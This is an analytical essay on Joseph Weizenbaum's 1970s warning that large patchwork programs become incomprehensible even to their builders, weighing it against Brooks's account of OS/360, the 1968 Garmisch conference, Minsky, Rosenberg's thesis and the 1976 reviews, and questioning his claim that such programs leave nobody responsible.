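# The 1970s warning that large programs become incomprehensible even to their builders

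## The warning and the programs it was about

In the 1970s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned that the largest computer programs were becoming impossible for people to understand. He argued that teams of programmers build such a program piece by piece over many years, and that by the time it goes into use most of them have left or moved on to other things. No single person or small group can then follow its inner workings, and people act on results that come from rules nobody can state. They cannot safely change the rules, because a large change to a program nobody understands will very probably break it, and they cannot switch the program off, because they depend on it. Nobody is accountable for the resulting decisions. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) spends only a few paragraphs on this warning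 and is mostly about how computers affect people's picture of themselves.

### Programs, patches and modules

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. People write it in a programming language, a notation with strict rules, and another program, the compiler, translates it into the machine's elementary operations. An operating system is the program that manages the computer. It starts other programs, divides memory and processing time among them, and handles the disks, printers and terminals. Everything else on the machine relies on it, so changing it can disrupt programs written by people who never heard of the change.

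Large programs differ from small ones in more than length. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) distinguished a program that only its author runs, on the machine where he wrote it, from a "programming system", a collection of programs that have to work together. Each part of a system must keep to an interface, an exact agreement about its inputs and outputs. Testers must also try the parts together in every combination they expect, because parts that work alone can fail together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. As a rule of thumb, Brooks estimated that a system component costs three times as much as a stand-alone program with the same function, and nine times as much if strangers must also be able to run, repair and extend it.

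Programmers usually try to keep large programs understandable by dividing them into modules. The rest of the program uses a module only through a defined interface, so people working elsewhere can ignore how it works inside. As long as everyone keeps to the interfaces, nobody needs to understand the whole program at once. A patch is a local change that fixes a fault or adds a function to a working program without redesigning the whole. One patch does little harm, but a program that has taken thousands may be full of special cases whose reasons only their authors knew, and of shortcuts that programmers in a hurry made by bypassing the interfaces.

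Weizenbaum thought some big programs were sound, and he named two theory-based examples: Dendral, which held a large stock of chemical knowledge, and Mathlab, which did the same for applied mathematics. A user who believes that Mathlab has got a result wrong can check it against the mathematics. Programming mistakes aside, Weizenbaum wrote, that user's quarrel is with a specific mathematical theory, not with the machine or its programmer. He worried instead about patchwork programs, which programmers string together from techniques that work in practice, with no explicit theory of the subject behind them. He added that their builders were borrowing techniques from the theory-based programs. This made the patchworks "work" better, but there was still no theory to check them against.

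People wrote all of these programs, but most of what is now called AI is trained. To train a model, engineers set up a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that adjusts them automatically until the model's output fits a body of data. The model's behaviour comes from these weights, none of which anyone chose by hand. A baffled programmer in 1972 could at least open the program's text and find a line that someone had written for a reason, but a model's weights contain no such lines. Weizenbaum describes people losing an understanding that they or their predecessors once had in pieces, whereas the makers of a trained model never had it in that form.

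### The author and the texts

The historian Sarasin recounts in *Schlecht gealtert* (2022) that Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a Berliner whose Jewish family fled the Nazis. Earlier in his career he had worked on the General Electric team that developed the first deposit-accounting computer system for the Bank of America, so he knew firsthand how large commercial software was built. He became famous for ELIZA, a conversation program of 1964–66.

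The article appeared in the journal *Science* on 12 May 1972. The book *Computer Power and Human Reason* followed in 1976, and the ninth of its ten chapters is titled "Incomprehensible Programs". The magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted the book's introduction that April. In it Weizenbaum recalls that he first hoped to dispose of his misgivings in a short article and wrote a paper, but could not stop thinking about the questions. In January 1980 his student Ronni Rosenberg submitted a master's thesis at MIT on this subject, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*. Rosenberg (1980) argued that people who cannot understand a system they depend on have to take its output on faith. Weizenbaum supervised the thesis, and a research contract with IBM, the largest computer maker of the time, funded it.

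Reviewers were divided over the book. Sarasin, who reread it more than forty years after its German edition, thinks it has aged badly, and he singles out the argument about programs that hardly anyone understands. He objects that people use many tools without understanding how they work, and he does not see why this means surrendering their reason. That seems right about users, but the warning depends on the claim about programmers, whom Sarasin mentions only in passing, with an "allegedly". A driver who does not understand the engine can take the car to a mechanic who does, whereas Weizenbaum claimed that nobody was left who understood certain programs.

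### The systems he had in mind

Weizenbaum's gravest examples were military: "target selection systems used in Vietnam and war games used in the Pentagon". The war games were computer simulations of conflict, which planners used to try out policies. He did not name a particular system, say how large it was or report a conversation with anyone who had worked on it, and none of the article's references deals with either kind. He may well have been right, and he had reason to complain of secrecy. He wrote that only censorship kept the public from knowing how many grave errors had already happened with non-nuclear weapons. Still, readers have only an informed insider's word for his military examples.

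The only failure for which Weizenbaum gave a date occurred on 11 September 1971, when a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once while a satellite was monitoring their instruments. He cited it to show how much damage a single mistake can do, and did not suggest that the people in charge were unable to understand their program.

The civilian examples are easier to check. He wrote that some compilers and operating systems had already become too complex for anyone to alter substantially. Certain large computers had operating systems that nobody liked, but too many people had come to depend on them to do away with them. He thought this merely inconvenient, but "another matter" when the system helps governments to make war. Again he gave no names, but a likely candidate is OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 line of computers, for which there is a good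 deal of first-hand testimony.

### OS/360 and the Garmisch conference

Frederick Brooks managed the OS/360 project during its main design period, in 1964 and 1965. He then left IBM for the University of North Carolina, where he tried to work out why programming had been so much harder to manage than building machines. Brooks reported that more than 1,000 people were working on OS/360 at its peak, including programmers, writers, machine operators, clerks and secretaries. Its design, construction and documentation probably took 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966.

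Brooks calculated how long the job would have taken a team small enough to keep the whole system in mind. He assumed ten people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and allowed another sevenfold gain because so few people would spend little time explaining things to one another. They would need 5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7) years, or about ten, and by then the product might well be obsolete. Both assumptions are generous to the small team. If Brooks was even roughly right, finishing a system of this size in time to be useful takes more people than can share a full understanding of it.

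OS/360 came out late, took more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform very well until several releases after the first. The control program, the core of the system, had flaws in design and execution throughout, and Brooks admitted that any user soon noticed how much better the system should be. But he also called it "quite reliable, reasonably efficient, and very versatile" by the time he wrote, and customers had adopted it widely. Weizenbaum's description fits in part, because people complained about the system and depended on it, but its builders did manage to improve it.

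Brooks's diagnosis was also different. He blamed the division of the design among many people, which had deprived the system of "conceptual integrity", the unity of a design that comes from one mind or a very few. He traced most of the flaws to 1964–65 and took responsibility for them. His account fits poorly with the picture of systems that have no authors, at least for this system's overall design. But a person can know why a design is poor without knowing what the code will do after the next change, and Brooks's admission doesn't address that second kind of knowledge.

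People in the software trade had been discussing such problems for some years. From 7 to 11 October 1968, the NATO Science Committee held a working conference at Garmisch, Germany, attended by more than fifty people from eleven countries. The organisers chose the title "software engineering" to be provocative, because it implied that software needed the theoretical foundations and practical disciplines that other branches of engineering already had. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) is an edited record of the discussions that names the speakers and keeps their disagreements.

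Growth was the first thing on people's minds. A European computer manufacturer that often had fewer than 50 programmers in 1958 probably had between 1,000 and 2,000 ten years later, according to one participant, d'Agapeyeff. Another, David, passed on a figure from IBM's head, T. J. Watson, that OS/360 had cost more than $50 million a year while it was in preparation, and at least 5,000 man-years. (This matches Brooks's number, but both may go back to the same reckoning inside IBM.)

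Several speakers came close to Weizenbaum's theme. Graham complained that builders worked for years, at tremendous expense, only to find that a system "which was not well understood to start with" did not work as they had expected. D'Agapeyeff gave the example of a hospital that runs all its work on one computer. The hospital's own programs rest on layers of software by other people, and if a new version of a lower layer leaves out something the old one contained, the programs above it may fail. Keeping such a system running while extending it becomes very expensive.

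Fraser's contribution is the most useful because he had seen the process happen and had acted on it. In one area of a system he worked on, complexity grew slowly and steadily, and more and more specialised additions seemed necessary. He traced this to an inadequate basic design. After his team replaced the faulty section of the system's core, the additions no longer seemed necessary. Weizenbaum would describe much the same patchwork growth four years later, but as immune to change. Fraser's team may have been able to change their system because they were still there and still knew the design.

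Others at Garmisch saw little to be alarmed about. Hastings, who worked with about fourteen large installations running OS/360, found that people were doing what they needed to do, more cheaply than ever, and seemed reasonably satisfied. Buxton estimated that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well. Kolence saw no crisis in payroll or sorting programs and attributed the trouble to large systems. Naur and Randell themselves cautioned that the conference had concentrated on problems and tended to underemphasise the field's achievements. In a later historical study, Hellige (2006) calls the conference's account of a "software crisis" greatly exaggerated and notes that it came with the organisers' own recipes for solving it. Fifty years after the conference, however, Randell (2018) wrote that some large made-to-order projects still suffer from problems all too similar to those of 1968.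 The complaint has held up better for very large systems than for software in general.

The people at Garmisch mostly feared software that came late, cost too much or failed, but Weizenbaum was more afraid of programs that worked well enough for organisations to depend on them. An organisation can abandon a program that fails outright, but it will build its routines around one that gives usable answers. By the time anyone asks how the program produces those answers, the organisation may be unable to do without them.

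### Earlier and parallel warnings

Weizenbaum credited the idea to Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener had written in *Science* in 1960 that people might not understand how a machine worked until long after it had finished its task. Marvin Minsky, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, wrote in a 1967 essay on programming that programmers lose track of how a program works as it grows by patches.

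The political theorist Langdon Winner applied the idea most broadly, devoting a chapter of *Autonomous Technology* (1977) to "Complexity and the Loss of Agency". Rosenberg used a passage from the book as the epigraph to her thesis. In it, Winner describes a technological society with so many parts and connections that nobody can comprehend the whole. Every day people encounter man-made things they cannot explain. They get by on the belief that the components usually work, that other specialists know what they are doing and that everything somehow fits together. Winner thought this way of understanding was more religious than scientific. His claim is much broader than Weizenbaum's but easier to accept, because it allows that a specialist somewhere may understand each part, while Weizenbaum held that sometimes nobody does, even within a single program.

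By 1980 the worry had apparently reached the management of the computer industry. Rosenberg reports that the vice-president for engineering at Burroughs, one of IBM's competitors, considered the incomprehensibility of large systems the industry's most serious problem, though her footnote gives the source only as "Hearsay".

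## The argument that patched programs end up understood by no one

Weizenbaum's claim that nobody answers for the decisions of big programs depends on a factual claim, that nobody understands those programs any more. Weizenbaum argued for it in a few paragraphs of the 1972 article, mixed with remarks on war and politics. Divided into its steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Teams build a very large system, often over many years.
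2. Most of the builders have gone by the time it comes into use.
3. No explicable theory stands behind the code.
4. So no person or small team understands the system when people begin to rely on it.
5. So its decisions follow rules that nobody knows explicitly.
6. A substantial change will very probably leave the whole system inoperable, so people can only add to it.
7. People cannot give the system up either, so one generation hands it on to the next, and it goes on growing.

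Long construction and the departure of the original programmers would not be enough to make a program incomprehensible. Engineers today can calculate what a hundred-year-old bridge will carry, even though its designers are dead, because they have its drawings and know mechanics. Programmers who inherit a patchwork program have its text, but no comparable theory for working out what it will do. Weizenbaum also assumed, without saying so, that the original programmers had not written down what they knew. If they had recorded their reasons well, their successors might understand the program even without such a theory.

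The claim that nobody knows the rules is true only in one sense of "know", since every rule was written in the program's text. People might no longer know why a rule had been added or what it did in combination with thousands of others. The claim that any large change will break the system does not follow from the earlier steps. The damage done by a change made without understanding the program depends on how closely the parts are connected and whether the programmers can test the change and reverse it. Weizenbaum called a breakdown "very likely" but gave no count of changes that had succeeded or failed.

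The argument also applies to programs written by one person. In an essay on compulsive programmers, Weizenbaum (1975) described a "hacker" who builds a large system without a plan. When some part fails in an unforeseen way, he repairs it so that the visible trouble disappears. Since he has no general theory of the whole, he ends up with a "chaotic aggregate of subsystems" and can find out how they affect one another only bit by bit, by experiment. He divides his time between adding features and trying to work out why the earlier ones misbehave. He is losing his understanding of the system even though he built it himself and still works on it. If the description is accurate, the argument rests mainly on the lack of a theory, and the departure of programmers only makes the problem worse.

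Similar material went into Weizenbaum's book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum (1976), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, called the programmer "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". But a programmer can write every law of such a universe and still fail to foresee how the laws will interact. The book's ninth chapter evidently applied the point to programs in general. The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, said the chapter's main point was that programs are not easily understood. A version of the argument's last step also appears in the book, in a passage reprinted by the blog The Technium, which says that once a computer is enmeshed deeply enough in the vital parts of a structure, nobody can remove it without fatal damage.

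Weizenbaum had earlier sounded more confident that programs could be understood. In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, *A Computer Program for the Study of Natural Language Communication between Man and Machine*, he applied to programming the maxim that to explain is to explain away. But he had written ELIZA himself and could explain it.

### A program with many authors

Five years before the article, Minsky (1967) had described how such programs grow, much more optimistically, in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*. He wanted to refute the popular belief that a computer can do only what its programmer has worked out exactly in advance. One of his examples was a question-answering program by Bertram Raphael, which had to decide whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". A sub-program, which Minsky compared to a small court of law, decided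 by searching the facts that users had already typed in. In a large program with many such sub-programs, each able to call on the others, even the programmer who laid down their principles has only a sketchy idea of when any of them will be used.

Another of Minsky's examples is a patch to a program that Warren Teitelman was developing for an old puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals eat the missionaries wherever they outnumber them. The first version got missionaries eaten, so Teitelman added a rule to reject any position with missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first bank. Minsky pointed out that a person could add this rule while knowing very little about how or where the program measured its progress.

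The rule is correct only because there are as many cannibals as missionaries. With a fourth cannibal, the program would accept a position with one missionary and one cannibal on the first bank and two missionaries outnumbered by three cannibals on the other. The next programmer would not learn this from the rule's wording.

If someone still got eaten, Minsky wrote, an outsider could either understand the program thoroughly and really fix it, or describe the faulty situation as best he could and add another patch. Rosenberg explained that commercial programmers so often patch because managers want the work done quickly and cheaply, and users want the system back in service. Tracking down a fault may teach programmers how they should have organised the program, but by then it is in operation and reorganising it costs too much. Programmers are also tempted to patch when nobody is hurrying them,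 because finding the fault is interesting and restructuring the program afterwards is tedious.

A programmer who goes on like this, in Minsky's words, "begins to hope instead of know". Minsky thought that some big programs had already reached this point, and that time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer from separate terminals, would soon make the problem worse. Several programmers would try the same program on different examples and insert their patches independently. The program would become more effective, but none of them would understand all of it. To people who say that a machine only does what its programmer told it to do, he answered, "There isn't any one programmer." He added that the patches would sometimes interact badly, and that perhaps nobody would be able to repair the result.

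The claim that no single programmer understands a whole large program is weaker than Weizenbaum's. If five programmers each understand a fifth of a program, they can still meet and try to work out why it did what it did. Weizenbaum had in mind systems whose programmers had mostly left, so they could no longer pool their knowledge this way.

### What a theory lets people check

A theory can help people understand even a very small program. Minsky printed a program of a few lines, which he attributed to Isaac Newton, for finding square roots. It starts with a guess of 1. It then divides the number by the guess, averages the quotient and the guess to get the next guess, and repeats these steps until the square of the guess is within 0.001 of the number. For the number 9, the successive guesses are 5, 3.4, 3.0235 and 3.0001. Every line is clear, but it takes a mathematical analysis to show that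 the guesses will settle on the right answer. Until someone has done that analysis, Minsky wrote, the program expresses "a useful but poorly understood idea".

Someone who knows the theory can also catch mistakes. In the essay's online text, the last line of the program prints the leftover error instead of the square root, so for 9 it would print about −0.00055. The answer should be about 3, so the output is clearly wrong, and someone who knows the method can see which line to correct.

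The same holds for large theory-based programs. Rosenberg's main example was MACSYMA, a very large system for solving problems in the integral calculus. (Weizenbaum's references for Mathlab include a paper on MACSYMA, so the two were apparently discussing the same or closely related work.) Suppose a user uses such a program to integrate 2x·cos(x²) and gets sin(x²). The user can differentiate the answer, get 2x·cos(x²) back, and know that the answer is right without having seen the code. Rosenberg observed that most users of MACSYMA could understand it well enough for their purposes in this way. They gave up on the details but understood what the system was meant to do and how it did it.

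A user of a patchwork program has nothing comparable to turn to. Weizenbaum illustrated the difference with cycling. A physicist can write down equations that anyone riding a bicycle must satisfy, whether or not the rider knows them. An engineer could also build a machine that rides by rules of thumb, such as shifting its weight to the left when it senses that it has been displaced to the left. Weizenbaum saw most work on getting computers to understand language as engineering of this second kind, judged only by whether the system performs. He wrote that he was "tempted to recite" how programmers get such systems to work with stratagems that have no theoretical foundation, but he did not do so, and the article contains no worked example of a patchwork.

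He did concede that practice can advance before theory for a while and even help it develop, as aircraft design and aerodynamics helped each other in the early twentieth century. This weakens the argument somewhat, because a patchwork may only be an early stage, as it was when people flew aeroplanes they could not yet fully explain. Whether theory can catch up in other fields depends on whether there is anything for it to describe. Rosenberg gave the example of a computer system for the Bank of America, a bank for which Weizenbaum had once helped to build one. Its designers found that no organised body of rules governed banking. Staff had successfully settled unusual cases informally, one by one. To write the program, the designers had to establish rules, which changed how the bank made decisions. There was no theory of banking that the programmers could build in or that a dissatisfied customer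 could later appeal to.

Rosenberg also saw a limit to what theories can do. A user who knows calculus can tell that MACSYMA has made a mistake, but this knowledge does not help anyone find the faulty line. The code may be largely incomprehensible, and a correction may make the system less reliable. Theory therefore protects people from one of Weizenbaum's two consequences, decisions made by rules that nobody knows, but may do little about the other, a system that nobody can safely change. Weizenbaum's own example of compilers fits this better than his contrast does. Programmers can check a compiler's output against the definition of the programming language, a very explicit standard, yet he counted some compilers among the programs that nobody could alter any longer.

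### Understanding that comes too late

In an argument that Weizenbaum quoted at length, Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand every element of any machine's behaviour eventually. But this may take them longer than the machine needs to do its work, or even years or generations, in which case their criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

Weizenbaum credited Wiener with the idea behind his argument, but the quoted passage does not mention teams, departures or patches. The two arguments are independent, so answering Weizenbaum's would not answer Wiener's. A program could have excellent records and a complete theory behind it, and everyone who wrote it could still be available. They would still be too late if it acted within seconds and they needed a month to analyse what it did.

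Wiener also supplied the question of whether people can understand a program in time, which is a better question than whether they can understand it at all. They need to understand a single decision before someone acts on it, and a program that keeps changing before its next change. Suppose an engineer needs a week to trace the effects of one patch, and her colleagues add two patches a week. After a year she understands only 52 of the 104 patches, although she could have understood any one of them.

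Cost further limits the time available for checking a computer's work. Rosenberg quoted John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who thought it simple economics that a well-paid employee cannot spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg replied that in vital decisions, such as those of military command, people cannot risk depending on the computer without good reason.

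The delay matters most when nobody can undo the result. A company can still pay what it owes if it discovers in June how its program miscalculated January's wages, but a government that finds out months later why its program recommended an attack can learn from the attack without being able to reverse it.

### Comprehensible to whom, and for what

Weizenbaum wrote of a "threshold of complexity", as if a system were either understood or not. Rosenberg thought this was too simple. She argued that incomprehensibility depends on the context in which people use a system and the criteria by which they judge it, and is not a property of the system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but too complex to understand for the analysts who try to modify it.

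Her supervisor, Weizenbaum, had argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that neither people nor machines can achieve absolute understanding, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. Rosenberg in effect applied this to the machines themselves. Nobody has to understand a system absolutely, and whether someone understands it well enough depends on what they want to do with it.

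A clerk needs to know which entries produce which bookings. A manager who relies on a program needs to know its limits and when to overrule it. A programmer who wants to change it has to predict how the change will affect the rest of the program, which is much harder. Rosenberg noted that people may know a system well enough to trust it in normal use but not well enough to risk modifying it. Weizenbaum described operating systems in much the same way, and this explains how thousands of people can work happily with a system that frightens the people who maintain it. Several of the computer scientists Rosenberg talked to had favourite examples of incomprehensible systems, often large operating systems.

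A person may know how a program works and still not know why it produced a particular result. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on the book, gives the example of a move by Deep Blue, the chess computer that played against the world champion Garry Kasparov.

Rosenberg's definition makes the warning less dramatic but easier to test, since one can check whether the programmers responsible for a system can change it without breaking it. Its weakness is that if comprehensibility depends on the criteria, anyone can make a system incomprehensible by raising them. For Weizenbaum's purposes, however, the criteria are fairly clear. Somebody must be able to explain a decision to a person who challenges it, and somebody must be able to change the rules without wrecking the system.

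### An illustration with twenty patches

A hypothetical example shows how quickly patches can become too complicated for the people who add them to follow. Suppose a program has twenty patches, each of which is on or off in a given case, depending on whether its condition applies. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of patches that might interfere with each other. Checking every possible combination would mean checking 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. One more patch would add only twenty pairs but double the number of combinations.

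If the program is divided into four modules of five patches each, and each module passes a single yes-or-no result to the rest of the program, there are far fewer cases to check. Each module has 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which a programmer can check without looking at the other modules, and the four results can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. That makes 4 × 32 + 16 = 144 cases, about 7,300 times fewer than in the undivided program.

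The reduction to 144 cases holds only if no patch reads or alters anything inside another module, shares memory with it, or depends on how long it takes. The programmers also have to know the right answer in each case, which requires something like a small theory of every module. If even one patch in the first module reads a value from inside the second, the programmers have to check the two modules together, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases instead of 64 and raises the total from 144 to 1,104. If such shortcuts connect all four modules, the total is back to more than a million.

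A computer checking one case a second could get through the million cases in about twelve days, though with forty patches it would need nearly 35,000 years. A large number of cases can still be easy to understand. If each patch adds a fixed fee to a bill, for example, the total for any combination is the sum of the fees that apply. People lose track when patches change one another's effects and no general rule describes how, so the lack of a theory matters more than the number of patches.

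### Replies from program design

Programmers were already looking for remedies when Weizenbaum's article came out. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra advocated structured programming. Many programs of the time were full of "go to" statements, which make the machine jump to another line, so a reader could not easily tell how the machine had reached a given line. Dijkstra wanted programmers to build programs from a few standard forms instead, such as "if this, then that" and "repeat until", each with one way in and one way out. A reader can then understand a small piece, treat it as a single step and move on to the larger piece that contains it.

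This makes it much easier to find out what the rules are, but it helps less with the reasons for them. "If the customer's code is 7, skip the credit check" is a well-structured statement, but the reader may not know why these customers skip the check, or what will happen elsewhere if they no longer do.

In 1972, David Parnas proposed a principle for dividing a program into modules, later known as information hiding. He argued that programmers should identify the design decisions that are likely to change, such as how the program stores its records, and confine each to its own module. If they later change a decision, they can rewrite that module and leave the others alone. Parnas's principle is the most direct answer to Weizenbaum's claim that large programs become immune to change, because it makes easier changes a goal of the design.

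Modular design works only as far as the designers can guess what will change. Rosenberg made this point about "hooks", the places programmers leave in a system for attaching extensions they foresee. She noted that programmers often have a severely limited view of which hooks to leave. A change nobody foresaw may cut across many modules at once, and the programmers then have to deal with the whole program again.

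Herbert Simon, who worked on both organisations and computers, gave a more general reason for hope. He argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. An observer can study each part for a while as if it were alone, and over longer periods needs to know only its overall effect on the rest. If large programs are like this, nobody has to keep a whole one in mind. Weizenbaum probably knew the argument, since it appears in Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. His article attacked that book on another question, whether human beings are simple, but did not answer Simon's argument about decomposable systems. Weizenbaum even praised programming languages for letting people describe processes in modular parts.

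Weizenbaum might have answered that programmers have to work to keep the interaction between modules weak. Organs and offices are physically separate, but a line of code in one module can affect any other unless the programming language or the programmers' discipline prevents it. He did remark, in his dispute with Simon, that programs are complex because the environments they have to deal with are complex. If he was right, programmers can divide a program cleanly only where its task can be divided.

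Rosenberg's objection to such remedies was broader. Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox, had said in a lecture at MIT that the source text completely defines a computer system. He wanted to make systems comprehensible through clearer hierarchies and interfaces and exact records of every change. Rosenberg thought his concern with changing programs was valid but his view of a system was much too narrow, because she counted the people who design, maintain and use a system as parts of it. Programmers can structure the finished text without structuring the process by which people decided what the program should do. If those people misunderstood the problem, the program will contain the same misunderstanding, however tidy its code is. She also quoted a 1979 lecture in which Weizenbaum denied that most large systems in use were "logically deterministic systems in any useful sense of the term".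 He thought it no longer made sense to treat their programs as texts that exist apart from the circumstances of their use.

Rosenberg seems right that nobody can learn from the code, however well structured, why the bank wanted a rule. But she underrated Lampson's records, which would preserve some of the history that departing programmers take with them. The records would also let later programmers undo a change that went wrong, which makes changes much less dangerous. Her wide definition of a system also blurs the warning, because people in any large organisation pursue purposes that nobody fully understands, with or without computers. Weizenbaum's argument was about a difficulty that comes from the programs.

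### What the reviewers of 1976 replied

John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence and the best-known critic of Weizenbaum's book, seems to have passed over the argument in his hostile review. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) goes through the five "main points" that McCarthy had found in the book: computers cannot reason as powerfully as people, there are tasks they should not do, science has given people a wrong view of the world, science is not the main source of knowledge, and certain people and institutions are bad. None of these concerns incomprehensible programs, and Weizenbaum did not object to the omission. He replied that the book's main point, so far as it had one, was that no single way of seeing the world is sufficient.

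Buchanan addressed the argument and largely accepted it. He was well placed to do so, because Weizenbaum gave Dendral as one of his two examples of a sound program and cited a paper whose first author was Buchanan. Buchanan called the difficulty of understanding programs "a great shortcoming", but said people in the field had noticed it. As a remedy, he proposed that a program should be able to display its line of reasoning from the problem to the solution, and that users should be able to query its assumptions and methods. He also expected a competent manager to understand the basis for the program's decisions and be willing to override them.

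This is a good answer for a program like Dendral, because a chemist can check each step of the reasoning against chemistry. A patchwork program could at most list the patches that took effect in a given case. That would give someone who objected to the decision something specific to dispute, which is more than Weizenbaum thought possible. But they still would not know why anyone had added those patches or whether it was safe to remove one.

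Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, who had attended a short seminar with Weizenbaum, also replied. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) took the worry to be that hackers with no understanding of theory would produce intelligent programs from which people would learn nothing about themselves. He considered it "exceedingly unlikely" that anyone could solve the problems of intelligence without a deep theory. He wrote that researchers in the field had been impressed by how well people solve computationally very difficult problems.

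Even if Kuipers was right, he had answered only part of the worry. Weizenbaum's argument doesn't require the program to be intelligent. A war game or an operating system only has to work well enough for people to depend on it, and programmers had shown that they could build such programs without a deep theory.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had helped start the Dendral project, expected nearly the opposite of what Kuipers expected, and trained AI models later tested both expectations. In a review he sent to the New York Times, Lederberg (1976) argued for letting programs evolve. People would start them off, and the dynamics built into the starting program would then make them more complex. He found it hard to see how programs that people had written out in detail could solve some of the more complex problems.

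Lederberg agreed with Weizenbaum that getting such a program to work does not explain anything. People might have "substantial power to solve problems" without understanding the problems. He also thought they should not trust the program merely because they believed they had designed it intelligently, since it had become another experiment, "to be validated only by experience". He complained, fairly, that Weizenbaum's criticism offered little help in recognising true understanding by any objective criterion.

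This is the strongest of the replies, because Lederberg accepted that nobody may understand the program but denied that this makes it useless. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, on the evidence of trials. But experience is a good guide only where similar cases come up often and people can recover from their mistakes. That is true of a payroll program but not of a program for planning a nuclear war, which nobody can try out. Rosenberg warned against using the public as experimental animals. She thought that where the consequences may be irreversible, people should not test a system's resistance to change by making a crucial modification and watching what happens.

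Experience with a program also goes out of date as programmers keep patching it. Suppose the owners in the example with twenty patches had seen the program handle all 1,048,576 combinations correctly. A twenty-first patch would double the number of possible combinations, so their experience would cover only half of them.

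## The argument that no one can then be held responsible

Weizenbaum argued in 1972 that when a program nobody understands does harm, nobody is responsible. He wrote that policy makers had surrendered their decisions to a technology they did not understand, while keeping up the illusion that they were still posing and answering the questions. Responsibility had "altogether evaporated", he wrote, leaving no right or wrong, no theory to agree or disagree with, and no basis on which to challenge "what the machine says".

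Weizenbaum compared this with the position of a bomber pilot, who never sees the village or the burning children and so does not feel responsible. He thought that computer war games and similar aids had an even more insidious effect on policymakers. The pilot at least knows that he released the bombs, but a planner who follows a program's recommendation can tell himself that he did not really choose the target.

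### A text without an author

Weizenbaum's father used to invoke the ultimate authority by telling him, "it is written." But Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine a human author, infer the author's values, and then agree or disagree. He argued that the systems in the Pentagon and similar ones elsewhere had "in a very real sense no authors", so nobody could judge them this way.

The comparison is good, but it doesn't quite support his conclusion. His father's phrase is the traditional way of citing scripture, which many authors, most of them unknown, wrote and revised over centuries. People have still argued with it. They also argue with tax laws, which committees draft and later parliaments amend. To argue with a rule, people need its text and some idea of the reasons behind it much more than they need a single author. People subject to a program's decisions usually have neither the text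 nor the reasons. They cannot see the code, and if they could, it might contain rules like Teitelman's rule about missionaries and cannibals, whose wording gave no hint of when it would fail.

People can also challenge some of a program's outputs without understanding the program, so it is too strong to say that there is no basis for a challenge. A customer who gets an absurd electricity bill can show that it is wrong by reading her meter. Predictions and recommendations are harder to dispute. If a program marks a village as an enemy base, nobody is going to ask the villagers, who are best placed to correct it.

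Even then, someone can object to relying on the program. A general who cannot say why it picked a village, and has no record of its past accuracy, has not given a good reason to bomb the village. Weizenbaum wrote as if an output stands until somebody refutes it, but whoever wants to act on it could be required to justify it first. Under that rule, the lack of an explanation would itself be a reason to refuse.

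### Explaining, blaming and paying

The argument conflates several meanings of "responsible". Suppose a company has sold a heating controller for fifteen years, and forty programmers have patched its software in that time. Two old patches interact, the boiler overheats, and steam scalds a tenant.

An engineer who joined the company last month might be able to explain what happened by tracing the fault to the two patches, but she is plainly not to blame for it. A person is normally to blame for a harm only if they contributed to it, could have acted otherwise, and knew or should have known of the danger. A manager who cancelled the safety tests to save money may be to blame, even though he has never read a line of the code. Liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm, and the company may owe the tenant money even if no employee did anything wrong and nobody ever finds the fault.

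Weizenbaum inferred that no one was responsible from the fact that no one could explain, but people are often to blame for acting in ignorance. Someone who relies on a system he knows he does not understand has made a choice, and others can hold him responsible for it. Weizenbaum's own word "abdicated" implies this, since people can abdicate only a duty they have. Delegating a decision is also different from abdicating it. A finance minister who acts on an economist's forecast probably could not reproduce the calculation, but parliament still expects her to answer for her choice of adviser and for what she did with the advice.

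The argument is stronger where nobody chose to rely on an incomprehensible system. At the heating company, the programmer who wrote the older patch could not have known about the newer one, and the programmer who wrote the newer one might have looked for conflicts but would have had hundreds of earlier patches to check. Each manager inherited a product that the business depended on and left it slightly harder to understand. Each of these people may have been a little careless, but not enough to deserve blame in proportion to the tenant's injuries.

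### Weizenbaum's own demand on computer scientists

Later in the same article Weizenbaum insisted that the computer scientist, "like everyone else, is responsible for his actions and their consequences". He wanted computer scientists to be modest in their claims, to make the limits and fallibility of their systems very clear, and to restrict the work they would take on. He admitted that responsibility is hard to accept when the authority to decide seems to rest with distant and anonymous forces. But he thought the belief that individuals are powerless was self-fulfilling and that people had to abandon it. He called it "thoroughly immoral" to justify doing the work by saying that someone else would do it otherwise.

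Taken literally, the two passages contradict each other. If no human is responsible for what the machine says, it is hard to see what its builders have to answer for. One could reconcile the passages by holding a programmer responsible for joining the project and for what he tells the customer about it, but not for every output ten years later. This removes the contradiction but leaves no one responsible for the later outputs.

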